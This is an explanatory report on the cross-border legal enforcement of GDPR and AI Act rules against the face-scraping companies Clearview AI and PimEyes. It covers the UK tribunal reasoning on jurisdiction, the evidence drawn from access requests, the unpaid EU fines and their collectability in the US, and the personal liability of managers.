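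Even a final victory for the regulator on jurisdiction would not decide whether Clearview must pay the fine. The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to a new First-tier panel, which must still decide whether Clearview broke the law and whether the penalty is proportionate. British law bars the regulator from collecting a penalty while an appeal is pending, so Clearview has not had to pay more than four years after the notice.

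### Whether Clearview itself monitors people

The First-tier Tribunal thought that creating face templates and sorting them by similarity does not amount to monitoring behaviour. It treated behaviour as something one describes with a verb: where people are, what they do or wear, whom they spend time with. A face template contains none of this, and sorting templates does not reveal it.

The Upper Tribunal considered this too narrow a view of the company's work. Besides the templates, Clearview keeps the pictures and the text around them, including names and descriptions from social media profiles. The Commissioner's lawyers gave the example of one man whose material took up 93 pages of the evidence. It included police mugshots and showed him smoking, drinking, performing music, carrying a handgun in his belt and spending time with a child. Clearview had collected all of it and made it searchable,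 whether or not a customer ever looked for him.

Clearview replied that monitoring requires someone to analyse or use the data, not just harvest and sort it. It said that none of its staff can see the data and that its software does not sort it by behaviour. The company relied on *Soriano v Forensic News* (2021), a case about articles that American journalists had published on a man living in Britain. The Court of Appeal remarked in that case that merely collecting data about someone might not amount to monitoring.

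The Commissioner compared Clearview to a hotel that leaves a camera running in its lobby and so monitors its guests even if nobody ever watches the recording. The judges accepted the comparison and held that monitoring includes automatically collecting, sorting and storing data with a view to later profiling, even when someone else does the profiling. They also observed that anyone who wants to monitor people will sort the data by identity rather than by behaviour.

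The hotel camera is a good answer to the claim that somebody must be watching, but it is less helpful on how Clearview organises its data. The judges described a filing system arranged person by person, but by Clearview's account one person's pictures come together only when a search runs. The Court of Appeal could therefore hold that nobody has a profile until a customer asks for one. That might not help Clearview, since it runs the search itself and the First-tier Tribunal found that it shares legal responsibility for searches with its customers.

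Clearview's lawyers may get further by pointing to how broad the definition of monitoring is. Many companies store personal data that others later use for profiling, and most have never thought of themselves as monitoring anyone. The judges limited the definition by considering the purpose for which the data is collected. Clearview's purpose was easy to prove because its "Lunch and Learn" marketing materials promoted the service as a way to learn about people as well as to identify them. Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that, at the October 2026 hearing, the company again denied that its technology monitors behaviour and warned that a deletion order could end its business.

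### Whether its work relates to its customers' monitoring

If Clearview does not monitor anyone itself, the regulator can still rely on the words "related to". The Commissioner reads them to mean that the GDPR covers a company whose processing is connected with monitoring by anyone, including the company's customers. Clearview says they cover only other processing done by the party that monitors, such as preparatory work.

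Clearview gave several reasons. The same words introduce the test for goods and services, which Clearview said covers only the seller. The European Commission's 2012 paper on the planned reform described companies that monitor people and did not mention their suppliers. Clearview said a supplier cannot know what its customers do with search results, and so could not tell whether British law applied to it. It also argued that courts should read laws with effects abroad as narrowly as the wording allows. It cited a 2021 ruling in which the UK Supreme Court held that the Serious Fraud Office could not demand documents held abroad by KBR, an American company with no presence in Britain.

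The last argument mattered most, because Clearview's barrister conceded that on an ordinary reading of the words the company would be in "grave difficulty". The Upper Tribunal rejected the argument. The statute in the KBR case did not mention foreign companies, whereas lawmakers wrote Article 3(2) specifically to reach them.

The judges also drew on an example in the EDPB's guidelines, in which an American company runs a health app that monitors Europeans and another American company stores the data in its cloud. The cloud provider falls under the GDPR even though it monitors nobody itself. The judges acknowledged that Clearview's position is different, because the cloud provider follows the app company's instructions while Clearview builds its database on its own initiative. But it would be odd if a supplier could escape the law by acting more independently.

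The First-tier Tribunal had reached the same result partly out of concern that companies could otherwise avoid the GDPR by outsourcing the monitoring. The Upper Tribunal was not persuaded by this concern, since such a contractor would be acting as the company's agent, and relied instead on the GDPR's wording. Clearview's marketing materials again counted against it on the question of what it could know about its customers. It might not know what happened after a particular search, but it knew in general what it was selling the service for.

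The regulator's weak point is the evidence. The behaviour has to take place in the UK, and the text accompanying one picture of the man in the 93 pages placed him in Memphis. Clearview objected that there was no evidence a customer had ever received a UK resident's data. The First-tier Tribunal had found it more likely than not that customers monitor people in the UK, and the Upper Tribunal upheld that finding, given the size of the database and the international nature of crime. Clearview also argued that so little activity could not justify applying the whole GDPR to it. The judges replied that Article 3(2) sets no minimum, and that scale matters only when a tribunal considers the penalty.

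### Whether work for foreign governments is exempt

Everyone in the case accepts that a British regulator cannot supervise foreign police forces, but they disagree about whether a private supplier has the same protection. The GDPR does not apply to activities "outside the scope of Union law". The First-tier Tribunal applied this exclusion to Clearview but gave almost no reasons, which the Upper Tribunal treated as an error in itself.

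Clearview argued that when an officer uploads a picture, its search and the officer's investigation become one activity, so regulating the search would mean regulating a foreign police force "by the back door". The Commissioner accepted that the exclusion covers foreign governments, but said it does not cover private companies that sell to them.

The campaign group Privacy International offered a third reading. *Clearview and the long arm of the law* explains that the group joined the case to oppose loopholes for international companies. Its lawyers argued that the exclusion concerns only the division of powers between the EU and its member states, for example over national security, and not foreign governments, which international law protects anyway.

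The judges adopted Privacy International's reading. The EU's Court of Justice had interpreted the exclusion narrowly, refusing to apply it to a Latvian register of drivers' penalty points. In *Schrems II* (2020), it had held that the GDPR covered Facebook's transfers of data from Ireland to the United States even if American security agencies later used the data.

The remaining question was whether international law protected Clearview directly. State immunity can extend to a government's agents, and in an earlier case an English court applied it to a Canadian bank that had acted for the central bank of Mongolia. Clearview did not claim to be anyone's agent, and such a claim would have been hard to reconcile with its defence on customers' monitoring, which stressed its independence from them. Some of its customers are private contractors, and the judges found no evidence that these exercise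 state power, so even if Clearview won on this question, the exemption might not cover everyone it sells to.

In another version of the argument, Clearview said that if only foreign governments do the monitoring, and the GDPR does not apply to them, then in law there is no monitoring for its work to relate to. The judges answered that the regulator had addressed the notices to Clearview, so it was Clearview's own processing that needed to fall within the GDPR. The only other question was whether someone was monitoring people in the UK, and it did not matter whether the GDPR governed that person. The Commissioner's lawyers added that Clearview's approach would leave a strange gap in the UK. If a British police force used the service, the rules on police data would apply to the force, but no data protection law would apply to Clearview.

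In the Court of Appeal, Clearview does not claim state immunity for its own activities, according to *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026). The article draws on the written argument of Privacy International, which supports the regulator on all three questions but argues only this one in detail.

### What each outcome would mean for other regulators

Clearview's appeal fails if the court finds that the company itself monitors people, as Privacy International pointed out. Otherwise, to win, Clearview still has to persuade the court either that its customers' monitoring does not count or that work for foreign governments is exempt.

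The ruling will not bind authorities in the EU, where only the Court of Justice can settle what the GDPR means. The Upper Tribunal did not rely on EU authorities' decisions either. Privacy International filed the Greek, Austrian and Dutch rulings on Clearview, but the tribunal would not admit new factual material. But because the UK and EU versions of Article 3(2) use the same words, lawyers across Europe will cite the British judgment.

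A finding that Clearview itself monitors people would help regulators most. They would have to prove only that a company had gathered data about people in their country and stored it for profiling, not who its customers were. The same reasoning would cover consumer services such as PimEyes, and probably data brokers that do not handle faces.

The court could instead decide that only the customers monitor people, but that Clearview's work is related to that monitoring and not exempt. Regulators would keep their power over such companies, but would have to show what the customers do and that some of it concerns behaviour in their own country. Britain showed this by inference. The same inference would be harder for Malta, which has about half a million inhabitants, few of whom are likely to appear in a foreign investigation. A company could weaken the inference further by blocking results linked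 to a particular country.

If the court held that the customers' monitoring does not count, a company could collect British faces, sell searches abroad and leave the analysis to its customers without coming under the UK GDPR. The Commission could still act against British users of the service. EU authorities, several of which have fined Clearview, could keep their own interpretation, but the company could cite a senior court's reasoning against them. The AI Act probably does not reach such a company either.

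An exemption for government work would make the law's reach depend on who a company's customers are. The law would still cover PimEyes, but a company that sold only to foreign police could collect anyone's face. Scrapers would have a legal reason to sell only to governments, which is how Clearview already describes its business. The exemption would matter least in Canada and Australia, because their regulators established jurisdiction over Clearview under different tests.

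## Who investigates, and how scraping is proved

Even where the law clearly reaches a company abroad, a regulator has to prove that the company holds the faces of people in the regulator's own country. Those people rarely know that it does, because a crawler that copies a photograph doesn't change the page or notify anyone. At most, the website's server logs the visit, and the person in the photograph never sees that log.

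Most cases therefore begin when someone asks the company for their data. Article 15 of the GDPR lets anyone ask a company whether it holds data about them and demand a copy, which the company must normally provide within a month. With a face search company, the person has to enclose a photograph, because the company can only find people by face. It runs the photograph through its search, as a customer would, and sends back the matches.

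This reply is unusually good evidence because the company produces it itself. It shows that the company copied the pictures and usually which pages they came from. It also shows that the company computed a face template from each picture, since the search works by comparing templates. The GDPR requires companies to be able to demonstrate that they comply, so the company then has to justify what it did, and the authority does not have to rule out every possible legal basis on its own.

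One person's matches don't show how many other residents are in the database, when the company collected their photos or whether a customer ever searched for them. To get the matches, the person also has to send another photograph to a company they already distrust.

### One complainant in Hamburg

Matthias Marx, a member of the German hacker association Chaos Computer Club, sent Clearview an access request in January 2020, two days after *The New York Times* exposed the company. According to EDRi's *How to Reclaim Your Face From Clearview AI* (2021), Clearview asked for a government identity document in addition to the photograph he had sent. Marx ignored this, and in February the company sent him his results anyway, including two pictures of him. It also confirmed that it had deleted the photograph he had sent.

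In May 2020 Clearview sent a second report that Marx had not asked for, apparently made with the photograph it claimed to have deleted. The new report also contained eight pictures of other people. A face search returns lookalikes along with true matches, so a reply to an access request can disclose strangers' pictures to the person who asked.

Marx complained to the Hamburg data protection authority on 18 February 2020. The authority first rejected the complaint because it thought the GDPR did not apply. After further submissions it opened an inquiry, and in August it ordered Clearview to answer 17 questions under threat of penalties. Clearview answered in September.

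By January 2021 the authority had changed its mind about jurisdiction, and it used Clearview's own report to explain why. Clearview had argued that it provided only a "snapshot" of pictures available online and so did not monitor anyone. In a letter of 27 January, the authority (HmbBfDI, 2021) pointed to the report's entry for an archive photo dated 28 November 2012 and to a later, updated entry. It reasoned that a company holding both was archiving sources over time. The older entry also described the people in the picture as students, which the authority counted as information about behaviour. Errors in the report did not change the authority's conclusion.

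A caption on a stock photograph is weak evidence of monitoring. The British regulator later gave the judges 93 pages about one man. But the Hamburg authority did not have to gather any evidence, because Clearview had compiled the report and sent it to the complainant.

The letter gave Clearview until 12 February to comment on an order that the authority intended to issue, though press reports often describe the letter itself as an order. The intended order covered only the deletion of Marx's face template, called a hash value in the letter, and not of his photographs. The privacy group noyb, which supported Marx, had argued for an order covering everyone in Europe. In *Clearview AI deemed illegal in the EU, but only partial deletion ordered* (2021), noyb objected that every other European would now have to file their own complaint.

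Clearview later claimed to have deleted certain data in the Hamburg case, according to *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon. That claim is hard to reconcile with the company's position that EU law does not apply to it. In November 2022 the authority told noyb that it had closed Marx's case and would continue on its own initiative. On 20 December it decided to take "no more supervisory measures", according to noyb's case log. After nearly three years, the case had at best removed Marx's template from a collection of billions of images.

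### Five countries at once

In May 2021 four campaign groups tried to move beyond complaints by single individuals. Privacy International, noyb, Homo Digitalis from Greece and the Hermes Center from Italy filed complaints on the same day with the authorities of France, Austria, Italy, Greece and the UK. The complaints again centred on access requests, according to Meyer (2021), in *European privacy activists launch international assault on Clearview AI’s facial recognition service*.

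In its defence, Clearview responded that the requests "only contain publicly available information, just like thousands of others we have processed". This amounted to an admission that it had found the complainants in its database. The company added that it had never had a contract with an EU customer, which addressed the GDPR's test for selling goods and services but not its test for monitoring.

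The Italian authority opened its inquiry after press reports, and the complaints that followed identified specific people in Italy. In 2022 it concluded that Clearview's service made it possible to track people in Italy, despite the company's claims.

The French authority, the CNIL, had been receiving complaints from individuals since May 2020. Its chair formally ordered Clearview to comply in *Decision n° MED 2021-134 of 1st November 2021* (2021). The complainants' letters showed how the company treated requests as well as what it held. Clearview limited people to two requests a year and to data from the previous 12 months, and it answered some of them only after repeated letters. The CNIL treated this handling of requests as a separate breach.

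When the Dutch authority announced its fine in September 2024, it also found that Clearview did not cooperate with people who asked to see their data. The authority has kept its exchanges with the company secret and declined Solomon's request for documents, saying that even the file names would reveal too much.

Authorities could also rely on what Clearview had made public about itself. Ton-That, then its chief executive, argued that the company could not delete French residents' data because a photograph does not reveal whether someone is French. If so, the company also cannot show that it has left them out. The size of the database suggests that it includes people living in the Netherlands, too. Roughly one person in 450 worldwide lives there, but even if only one in 10,000 of the 50 billion images that Clearview claimed in 2024 showed a Dutch resident, that would be 5 million pictures.

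Clearview hardly disputed any of this. In response to the Dutch fine, its chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, denied that the company had an office, customers or any other activity that would bring it under the GDPR. Proving that Clearview scrapes faces has been the easier part of these cases, since the company advertises that it does.

### Why no authority leads

If a company has its main European office in Dublin, the Irish authority normally leads cross-border GDPR cases against it, and the other authorities work through the Irish one to reach a single decision for the whole EU. This system does not apply to Clearview, which has no office in the EU. Any national authority may act against Clearview, but can fine it only for what it did to people in that authority's own country, as heise online's *Clearview* reported in the Dutch case. noyb argued that deletion orders and bans can reach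 further, and that the Hamburg authority could prohibit Clearview's processing across the EU, but the authority did not try to do so.

The groups had hoped for a unified response to their complaints of May 2021. France, Italy, Greece and the UK fined Clearview, but Austria did not. According to IAPP's *Austria's DPA rules on Clearview AI's data processing*, the Austrian authority told the company to delete one complainant's data and appoint a representative in the EU, but imposed no general ban. noyb's lawyer Felix Mikolasch said Clearview's processing seemed to be illegal only for people who complained.

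Under this arrangement, one slow or reluctant authority cannot hold up the others. But each must find its own complainants, write its own decision and deliver it to New York. Germany divides the work further, with each state supervising private companies separately.

### When the company does not answer

Clearview did not respond to the CNIL's formal notice and skipped its hearing a year later. Greek officials say it did not respond at any stage of their case. Greece sent its decision through its consulate in New York, which recorded in September 2024 that nobody had come to receive it. Italy also tried its consulate and has had no reply. The GDPR requires foreign companies in Clearview's position to appoint a representative in the EU, partly so that authorities have somebody to write to. Vlačihová reported in 2026 that Clearview still had none.

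This evidence may also be getting harder to obtain. A Solomon reporter based in the EU sent Clearview an access request for the 2025 investigation and got no answer. One unanswered request does not prove a change of policy, but in 2021 the company boasted that it had processed thousands. If it has stopped answering them, new complainants cannot prove in the way Marx did that it holds their faces.

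If a company does not respond, an authority can still rule on the evidence it has, and failing to answer an access request is itself a breach. But the authority will lack facts held by the company, such as how many residents are in the database and whether the company has deleted anyone from it. It can seek some of these facts from others, such as the police forces on the customer list leaked in 2020, because it can inspect a user in its own country even if the supplier never replies.

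### PimEyes, easy to test and hard to find

PimEyes presents the opposite problem. Anyone can search it, so complainants can find out whether it has their face without the company's cooperation, but finding the company is much harder.

PimEyes denies that it processes biometric data. It told the Italian newsroom IrpiMedia, Solomon's partner, that it uses "photo indexing to compare images". This is implausible, because software that indexes whole images can find copies of a picture, but PimEyes finds different pictures of the same person. In 2020 journalists at netzpolitik.org, a German news site on digital rights, found that it worked even on people seen from the side or in the background. The data protection authority of the German state of Baden-Württemberg cited their research in a first public warning (LfDI Baden-Württemberg 2020). PimEyes was then advertising 900 million faces, up from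 100 million in 2018.

PimEyes started in Poland, has since claimed to be based in the Seychelles and Belize, and now seems to be in Dubai, according to noyb's *No action taken against PimEyes*. Its owner is easier to identify. Giorgi Gobronidze, a Georgian scholar of international relations, bought it in December 2021, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facial recognition tool PimEyes allegedly could contribute to child exploitation*. The US senator Blackburn (2025) wrote to him as owner and chief executive after activists used the service to identify immigration officers.

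The Baden-Württemberg data protection authority opened a proceeding against PimEyes on 26 May 2021. In LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Gesichtserkennung* (2021), the authority's head, Stefan Brink, warned of the loss of anonymity. PimEyes had four weeks to answer questions about its biometric data, according to MLex's *Facial recognition company PimEyes has four weeks to answer German watchdog's questions* (2021). No outcome had become public by early December 2026.

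Hamburg also had a complaint about PimEyes, dated 31 July 2020. The complainant was again Marx, as kantorkel (2026) confirmed in *No tolerance for biometric mass surveillance* on the Chaos Computer Club's website. In August 2022 the Hamburg authority told noyb that it could not enforce a decision against PimEyes, and that the Polish authority was not competent unless somebody proved that PimEyes had an establishment in Poland. A real Polish office would have given the case a lead authority. In October 2023 noyb sent extracts from the Polish company register and an address that PimEyes had used.

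A year later the Hamburg authority offered to look for new ways to proceed and asked for documents from 2020, according to PPC Land's *noyb sues Hamburg DPA as PimEyes keeps scanning faces unhindered*. By December 2024 Marx had not found them. Saving dated copies of the search results would help anyone who files such a complaint, since the authority may ask for them years later.

In its decision of 7 November 2025, the authority considered PimEyes unlawful and found that it should have answered Marx's requests for access and deletion. But it only sent the company an "information letter", because PimEyes appeared to be in Dubai and did not reply to enquiries. According to noyb, the authority had apparently never checked whether any of the addresses on the website were genuine.

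Marx sued the authority on 30 April 2026 with noyb's support. His side argues that the authority could freeze PimEyes's money in Europe, order its service providers to delete data or act against Gobronidze personally. The authority can point out that an order nobody obeys uses up staff time and changes nothing. In *Land Hessen* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice held that authorities need not use their corrective powers after every breach, for instance if the company has already fixed the problem. PimEyes has not done so, which favours Marx. No ruling in his case was public by early December 2026.

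Even less is publicly known about the British complaint. Biometric Update reported it in November 2022. Three years later somebody asked the ICO for its correspondence, findings and assessments on PimEyes, describing it as a trading name of Carribex Ltd. The ICO's log entry, *IC-451044-S1W9* (2025), gives the outcome as "Information withheld". Outsiders cannot tell whether the ICO is investigating the complaint, has closed it or never took it up.

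### The AI Act's authorities

The AI Act offers a second route against PimEyes, and its territorial scope is less of an obstacle because the company sells to people in the EU. *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* (Köver, 2026) reports that a subscription in Germany costs €32.90 a month and allows up to 75 searches a day.

National market surveillance authorities enforce the scraping ban, and the European Data Protection Supervisor does so for the EU's own institutions. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. The Commission can open an infringement procedure against a country that fails to do so, according to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*.

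Many countries missed the deadline. According to the tracking site artificialintelligenceact.eu, by 17 June 2026 nine of the 27 member states had named both their market surveillance authority and the separate body that oversees product certifiers. Another 12 had done part of this or had a bill pending, and six had named nobody. However, *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, reports that the member states did notify their lists. The two sources probably measure different things, because a list can include many existing product regulators, such as those for toys or medical devices, without anyone having the job of pursuing face scrapers.

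Neither count covers staff, so it is unclear how many countries have people working on the bans. Germany's law, passed after the June count, took effect on 29 July 2026 and put the Bundesnetzagentur, the regulator for telecoms and energy networks, in charge. The bill estimated the agency's annual staff costs for the new tasks at €3.678 million. At an assumed €90,000 per person, that pays for about 40 people, who must also handle the rest of the agency's AI Act work, including advice to companies.

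The Bundesnetzagentur's guidance, *Prohibited practices*, gives the example of a banned tool that indiscriminately extracts faces from social media to build a database of several billion images. PimEyes is much like this tool. Köver notes that the agency can demand information and documents from PimEyes without waiting for a complaint.

A case against PimEyes under the ban would still need proof that the company has added faces since the ban began on 2 February 2025, which the GDPR cases did not require. A match does not reveal when the company collected the picture. An investigator could test whether it is still collecting by putting new photographs of a volunteer on a new public page, waiting some weeks and then searching PimEyes for the volunteer's face. A result linking to that page would prove that the database is still growing, and the page's server log might show when the crawler visited.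 If the company had no reason to look for the volunteer, the result would also be evidence that the scraping was untargeted. Testing PimEyes this way would cost little more than a subscription.

As of 6 December 2026, there were no public reports of any member state's authority opening or deciding a case under Article 5(1)(e). An authority may be investigating without announcing it. When netzpolitik.org asked about PimEyes in October 2026, the Bundesnetzagentur declined to comment on planned or current proceedings but said it had received one complaint.

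## Fining a company abroad and trying to collect

In the older data protection cases, four EU authorities fined Clearview a total of €95.7 million between February 2022 and May 2024, and a fifth, Austria's, found its work unlawful but did not fine it. By April 2025 the company had paid none of the fines, according to Solomon. Six months later, noyb still described it as ignoring the authorities.

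### Six decisions

The figures below come from the authorities' own decisions and from the summaries they publish through the EDPB.

| Country | Date | Sum | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 10 February 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting and processing data on people in Italy, erase existing data, appoint an EU representative |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Answer the complainant's access request, stop collecting and processing data on people in Greece, delete existing data |
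| France | 17 October 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting and processing data on people in France without a legal basis, answer access requests, delete existing data; €100,000 for each day of delay after two months |
| France | 13 April 2023 | €5.2 million | Penalty for failing to prove compliance with the October order |
| Austria | 10 May 2023 | none | Erase one complainant's data, appoint an EU representative |
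| Netherlands | 16 May 2024 | €30.5 million | Four orders to end continuing breaches, with further penalties for disobeying them |
| **Total** | | **€95.7 million** | |

The British fine, which Clearview is still contesting, is in addition to the EU fines. Press reports often put the EU total at roughly €100 million. The total would reach that figure if the Dutch authority charged its penalties for non-compliance in full. Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO* reports that these penalties can exceed €5 million.

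Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million, the GDPR's fixed maximum. In France, the sanctions committee of the data protection authority, CNIL, set the fine without knowing the company's turnover. *Restricted Committee Deliberation No. SAN-2022-019 of 17 October 2022 concerning CLEARVIEW AI* (2022) notes that Clearview had not disclosed its turnover and cites only a press report that valued the company at €130 million in early 2021. The committee considered the case serious because the database held more than 20 billion images and several million people in France were likely to be affected. Clearview also had no legal basis for processing the images, turned them into biometric data, and had answered one questionnaire in part and nothing afterwards. The committee concluded that these facts justified €20 million but gave no formula for the amount.

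The daily penalty was meant to add pressure after the fine. Clearview sent no proof of compliance within the two months, so the committee charged it €5.2 million, according to the EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2023). That equals 52 days at the full rate, although the deadline had passed more than three months earlier. If the CNIL had kept charging the full rate, the total would have reached around €140 million by December 2026. In October 2025, noyb put all the fines at roughly €100 million, which is too low to include another charge on that scale, so the CNIL seems to have stopped adding to a debt it could not collect.

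The Dutch authority went above €20 million, apparently because it added up fines for separate breaches. Its EDPB summary lists several, including two access requests that the company never answered. The authority also took it as a sign of intent that Clearview had carried on after other EU authorities sanctioned it, according to the Library of Congress's *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU’s General Data Protection Regulation* (2024). The unpaid fines of 2022 therefore helped to justify a larger one in 2024, which also went unpaid.

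Austria's authority reached the same legal conclusions as the other four but imposed no fine. The EDPB's *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023) records that the authority found the complainant's privacy clearly outweighed Clearview's purely commercial interests. Clearview has so far paid none of the fines imposed by the other four authorities.

### Clearview's answer

Clearview maintains that the fines have no legal force. After the first French decision, it denied that the CNIL had jurisdiction (Biometric Update, *Clearview denies jurisdiction of French regulator in response to €20M fine*). When the Dutch fine became public in September 2024, Mulcaire, its chief legal officer, called the decision "unlawful, devoid of due process" and "unenforceable" (Claims Journal, *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog*, 2024). The Dutch authority noted that Clearview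 had lost its right to appeal because it never objected to the decision. According to noyb, the company did not challenge the other EU decisions either.

Clearview's claim that the fines are unenforceable has been accurate so far, but its complaint about due process is harder to defend in the French case. Clearview answered the CNIL's questionnaire in November 2020, so it knew of the investigation from the start. The CNIL then sent a formal order, two reminders and the investigator's report, and on 20 September 2022 somebody signed for the letter summoning the company to its hearing. Clearview has a better argument in the Greek case, because Greece's consulate never managed to deliver the decision.

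Staying silent may also be sound legal strategy. A company that defends itself on the merits in a foreign proceeding can be treated as having accepted the foreign authority's jurisdiction, which makes the result easier to enforce in the company's home country. Staying away preserves its objection to jurisdiction. The company loses the case abroad, but the loss matters little if nobody can collect the fine.

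### Why the money stays in New York

Collecting a fine from a local company is routine. In Greece, the data protection authority passes the fine to the tax office, which registers it as a debt and can then seize property. The authority did not pass on Clearview's fine. A spokesperson told Solomon that the authority could not go ahead with registration because the company has no economic activity in Europe.

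An authority normally has to deliver a decision formally, a step lawyers call service, before anyone can enforce it. Ordinary post may inform a company without counting as service. The main treaty on service, the Hague Service Convention of 1965, covers civil and commercial matters, and many European countries do not regard a regulator's fine as either. Greece and Italy therefore had to use their consulates in New York, but a company can frustrate that method by not turning up.

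Even after properly serving a decision, an authority needs assets it can seize to collect the fine. Clearview appears to have no office, bank account or other property in the EU, and it says it has no customers there whose payments an authority could intercept. This is the main difference from the GDPR cases against Google, Amazon and Meta, which have subsidiaries and revenue in Europe. Experts told Solomon that the EU has been able to hold such companies to account.

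The authority could instead ask a court in New York, where the assets are, to enforce the fine. American courts regularly enforce foreign judgments for unpaid debts or compensation, but they generally refuse to enforce foreign penalties, a rule that Chief Justice John Marshall stated in 1825. In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the US Supreme Court held that a law is penal if its purpose is to punish an offence against the public rather than to give a private person a remedy. A GDPR fine punishes the company and goes to the state, so it is hard to see how it could avoid being treated as a penalty. New York's statute on foreign money judgments also excludes fines and other penalties, and a regulator's decision is not a court judgment.

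The same distinction suggests a way around the rule. If Europeans sued Clearview in a European court for compensation under the GDPR and won, the judgment would be a private remedy, which a New York court could in principle enforce. But the New York court would first have to accept that the European court had jurisdiction over a company with no presence in Europe, and the claimants would have to prove harm from a search they may never have known about.

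A treaty could oblige governments to help collect each other's data protection fines. No such treaty exists between the US and EU countries, and the Greek tax office told Solomon that it cannot easily collect fines from companies outside the EU without one. There is a precedent in tax treaties, under which the US already helps a handful of countries, including France and the Netherlands, collect unpaid taxes. Taxes were once as unenforceable abroad as fines, but governments agreed to an exception because each had tax debtors in the other's territory. American regulators have less to gain from a deal on privacy fines, since the US has no general federal privacy law.

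### Asking American authorities for help

Italy has tried to get around the failed delivery by asking the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, to notify Clearview officially. Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* reports that Guido Scorza, a board member of the Italian authority, hopes an American judge could then issue an enforcement order, and regrets that there is no international convention to rely on. According to Solomon, France has reportedly approached the FTC as well.

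The FTC could help foreign regulators investigate Clearview, but it has no general power to collect another country's fines. The US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 allows it to share information with foreign agencies and to investigate on their behalf if the conduct resembles something American law also forbids. It could question Clearview under that law and might obtain the facts the company has withheld from European authorities.

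Scorza's plan would therefore solve only the first problem. Once notified, Clearview could no longer say that it never received the Italian decision. The judge would still face the rule against enforcing foreign penalties, so Scorza's hope depends on finding a court willing to treat this fine differently. Notification would be more useful against the company's managers, who would find it harder to deny that they personally knew of the Italian order.

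European officials knew about the problem before any of the fines. A study that the EDPB commissioned in 2021 warned that GDPR fines might be unenforceable abroad. As Solomon summarises it, the study classed such fines as matters of public law, which countries normally exclude from cross-border enforcement unless a treaty provides for it. It proposed two interim measures, which were formal agreements between EU authorities and regulators elsewhere, and treating serious GDPR breaches like cross-border crimes. The GDPR has required the Commission and the national authorities to develop international cooperation since it took effect in 2018.

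In 2024 the Italian state's lawyers recommended hiring an American law firm. Whether that makes sense depends on the chance of success. At 5 percent, Italy's €20 million claim is worth about €1 million before legal costs, and a contested case that goes to appeal in New York could easily use that up. Most of the benefit of winning would also go to others, since a ruling that Italy could enforce its fine would help France, Greece and the Netherlands at no cost to them. Each authority therefore has a reason to let another go first. A Greek official told Solomon that if anyone finds a way to enforce the fine, "we want to know it".

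The four authorities could remove this obstacle by sharing the costs of one test case. The same 5 percent chance would then apply to claims worth €95.7 million. According to Solomon, authorities that have sanctioned Clearview consult each other informally, but they have no formal way to act together, and their national rules on collection differ.

### What an uncollected fine weighs

Fines are supposed to deter, and the GDPR requires them to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". A company that weighs up whether to obey has to compare the cost of obeying with the expected cost of the fine:

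expected cost = fine × chance of having to pay it

If Clearview put its chance of having to pay at 5 percent, the expected cost of the €95.7 million in penalties would be about €4.8 million. The 5 percent is an assumption, and the company may well think it too high because none of the authorities has collected anything.

Clearview does not publish its accounts, but in 2023 CPO Magazine cited estimates that put its annual revenue at roughly $1 million to $5 million. An expected loss of €4.8 million is about one year's revenue at the top of that range and about five years' revenue at the bottom. Revenue has probably grown since, as Solomon reported in 2025 that the company had secured $9 million in US government contracts. Even so, an expected loss of this size is not trivial for a small firm.

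Whether the fines are large enough to make Clearview comply depends on what complying would cost. If Clearview could remove Europeans and keep everyone else, it would lose little, because it sells mainly to American police, who mostly look for people in America. An expected cost of €4.8 million might be reason enough to comply. But the company says it cannot tell which faces belong to Europeans, and it warned the Court of Appeal in London that a deletion order could end its business. If that is true, complying would cost it the whole company, which the press valued at €130 million in 2021. By that valuation, paying every EU fine in full would be cheaper.

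The company could not pay the fines in full. They total €95.7 million, about 20 years of revenue at $5 million a year. The fines do not harm the company as long as nobody can collect them, but being forced to pay would bankrupt it. Its shareholders would then lose their investment but generally not their other property. If one fine became collectable, the others probably would too, since a court that enforced one would have little reason to refuse the rest.

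Another large fine would therefore change little. At a 5 percent chance of payment, a further €20 million adds €1 million to the expected cost. Raising the chance of payment on the existing fines to 25 percent would add about €19 million. European authorities have put most of their visible effort into the size of the fines, three of which had already reached the fixed maximum by 2022.

The formula also leaves out some costs. Clearview cannot open an office in the EU or take on European customers without giving the authorities something to seize. The fines may also make the company worth less to a buyer with European subsidiaries, which would have to consider whether it would become liable for them. It is difficult to say how much the fines have deterred Clearview from doing business in the EU, because it had already told campaigners in May 2021, nine months before the first fine, that it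 had never had a contract with an EU customer.

The Greek authority did not expect to be paid. According to two of Solomon's sources, it considered a reprimand but chose the maximum fine for its symbolic value. One official called this a "strategy of name and shame". Publicity works better against companies that need the public's goodwill than against one whose customers are police forces. The CNIL published its decision partly because most people in Clearview's database had never heard of the company, but it also decided to remove the company's name from the published text after two years.

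### Holding the managers liable

A company can stay out of Europe permanently more easily than the people who run it. When the Dutch authority announced its fine, its chair, Aleid Wolfsen, said it would examine whether it could hold Clearview's management personally liable and fine them too. Computable's *AP toont tanden in acties tegen Uber en Clearview* (2024) reported that the authority was considering this step in case the fines proved uncollectable, as they had in France and Greece. The step would apply to Ton-That and his fellow directors.

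Dutch law allows authorities to fine people who directed a company's offence. Roughly, managers are liable if they knew of the breach or accepted the risk of it, had the power to stop it, and did nothing. The evidence against Clearview's management looks strong on all three points. The Dutch regulator has already found that the company knowingly continued the breach, and Clearview's public replies to each fine show that its leadership knew about the fines. Scraping is also the core of the business, so no director could plausibly blame a junior employee.

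Individuals would be liable for the time they were in charge. Ton-That had stepped down as chief executive by April 2025, so the authority could pursue him for the years before he left but would need a separate case against his successors.

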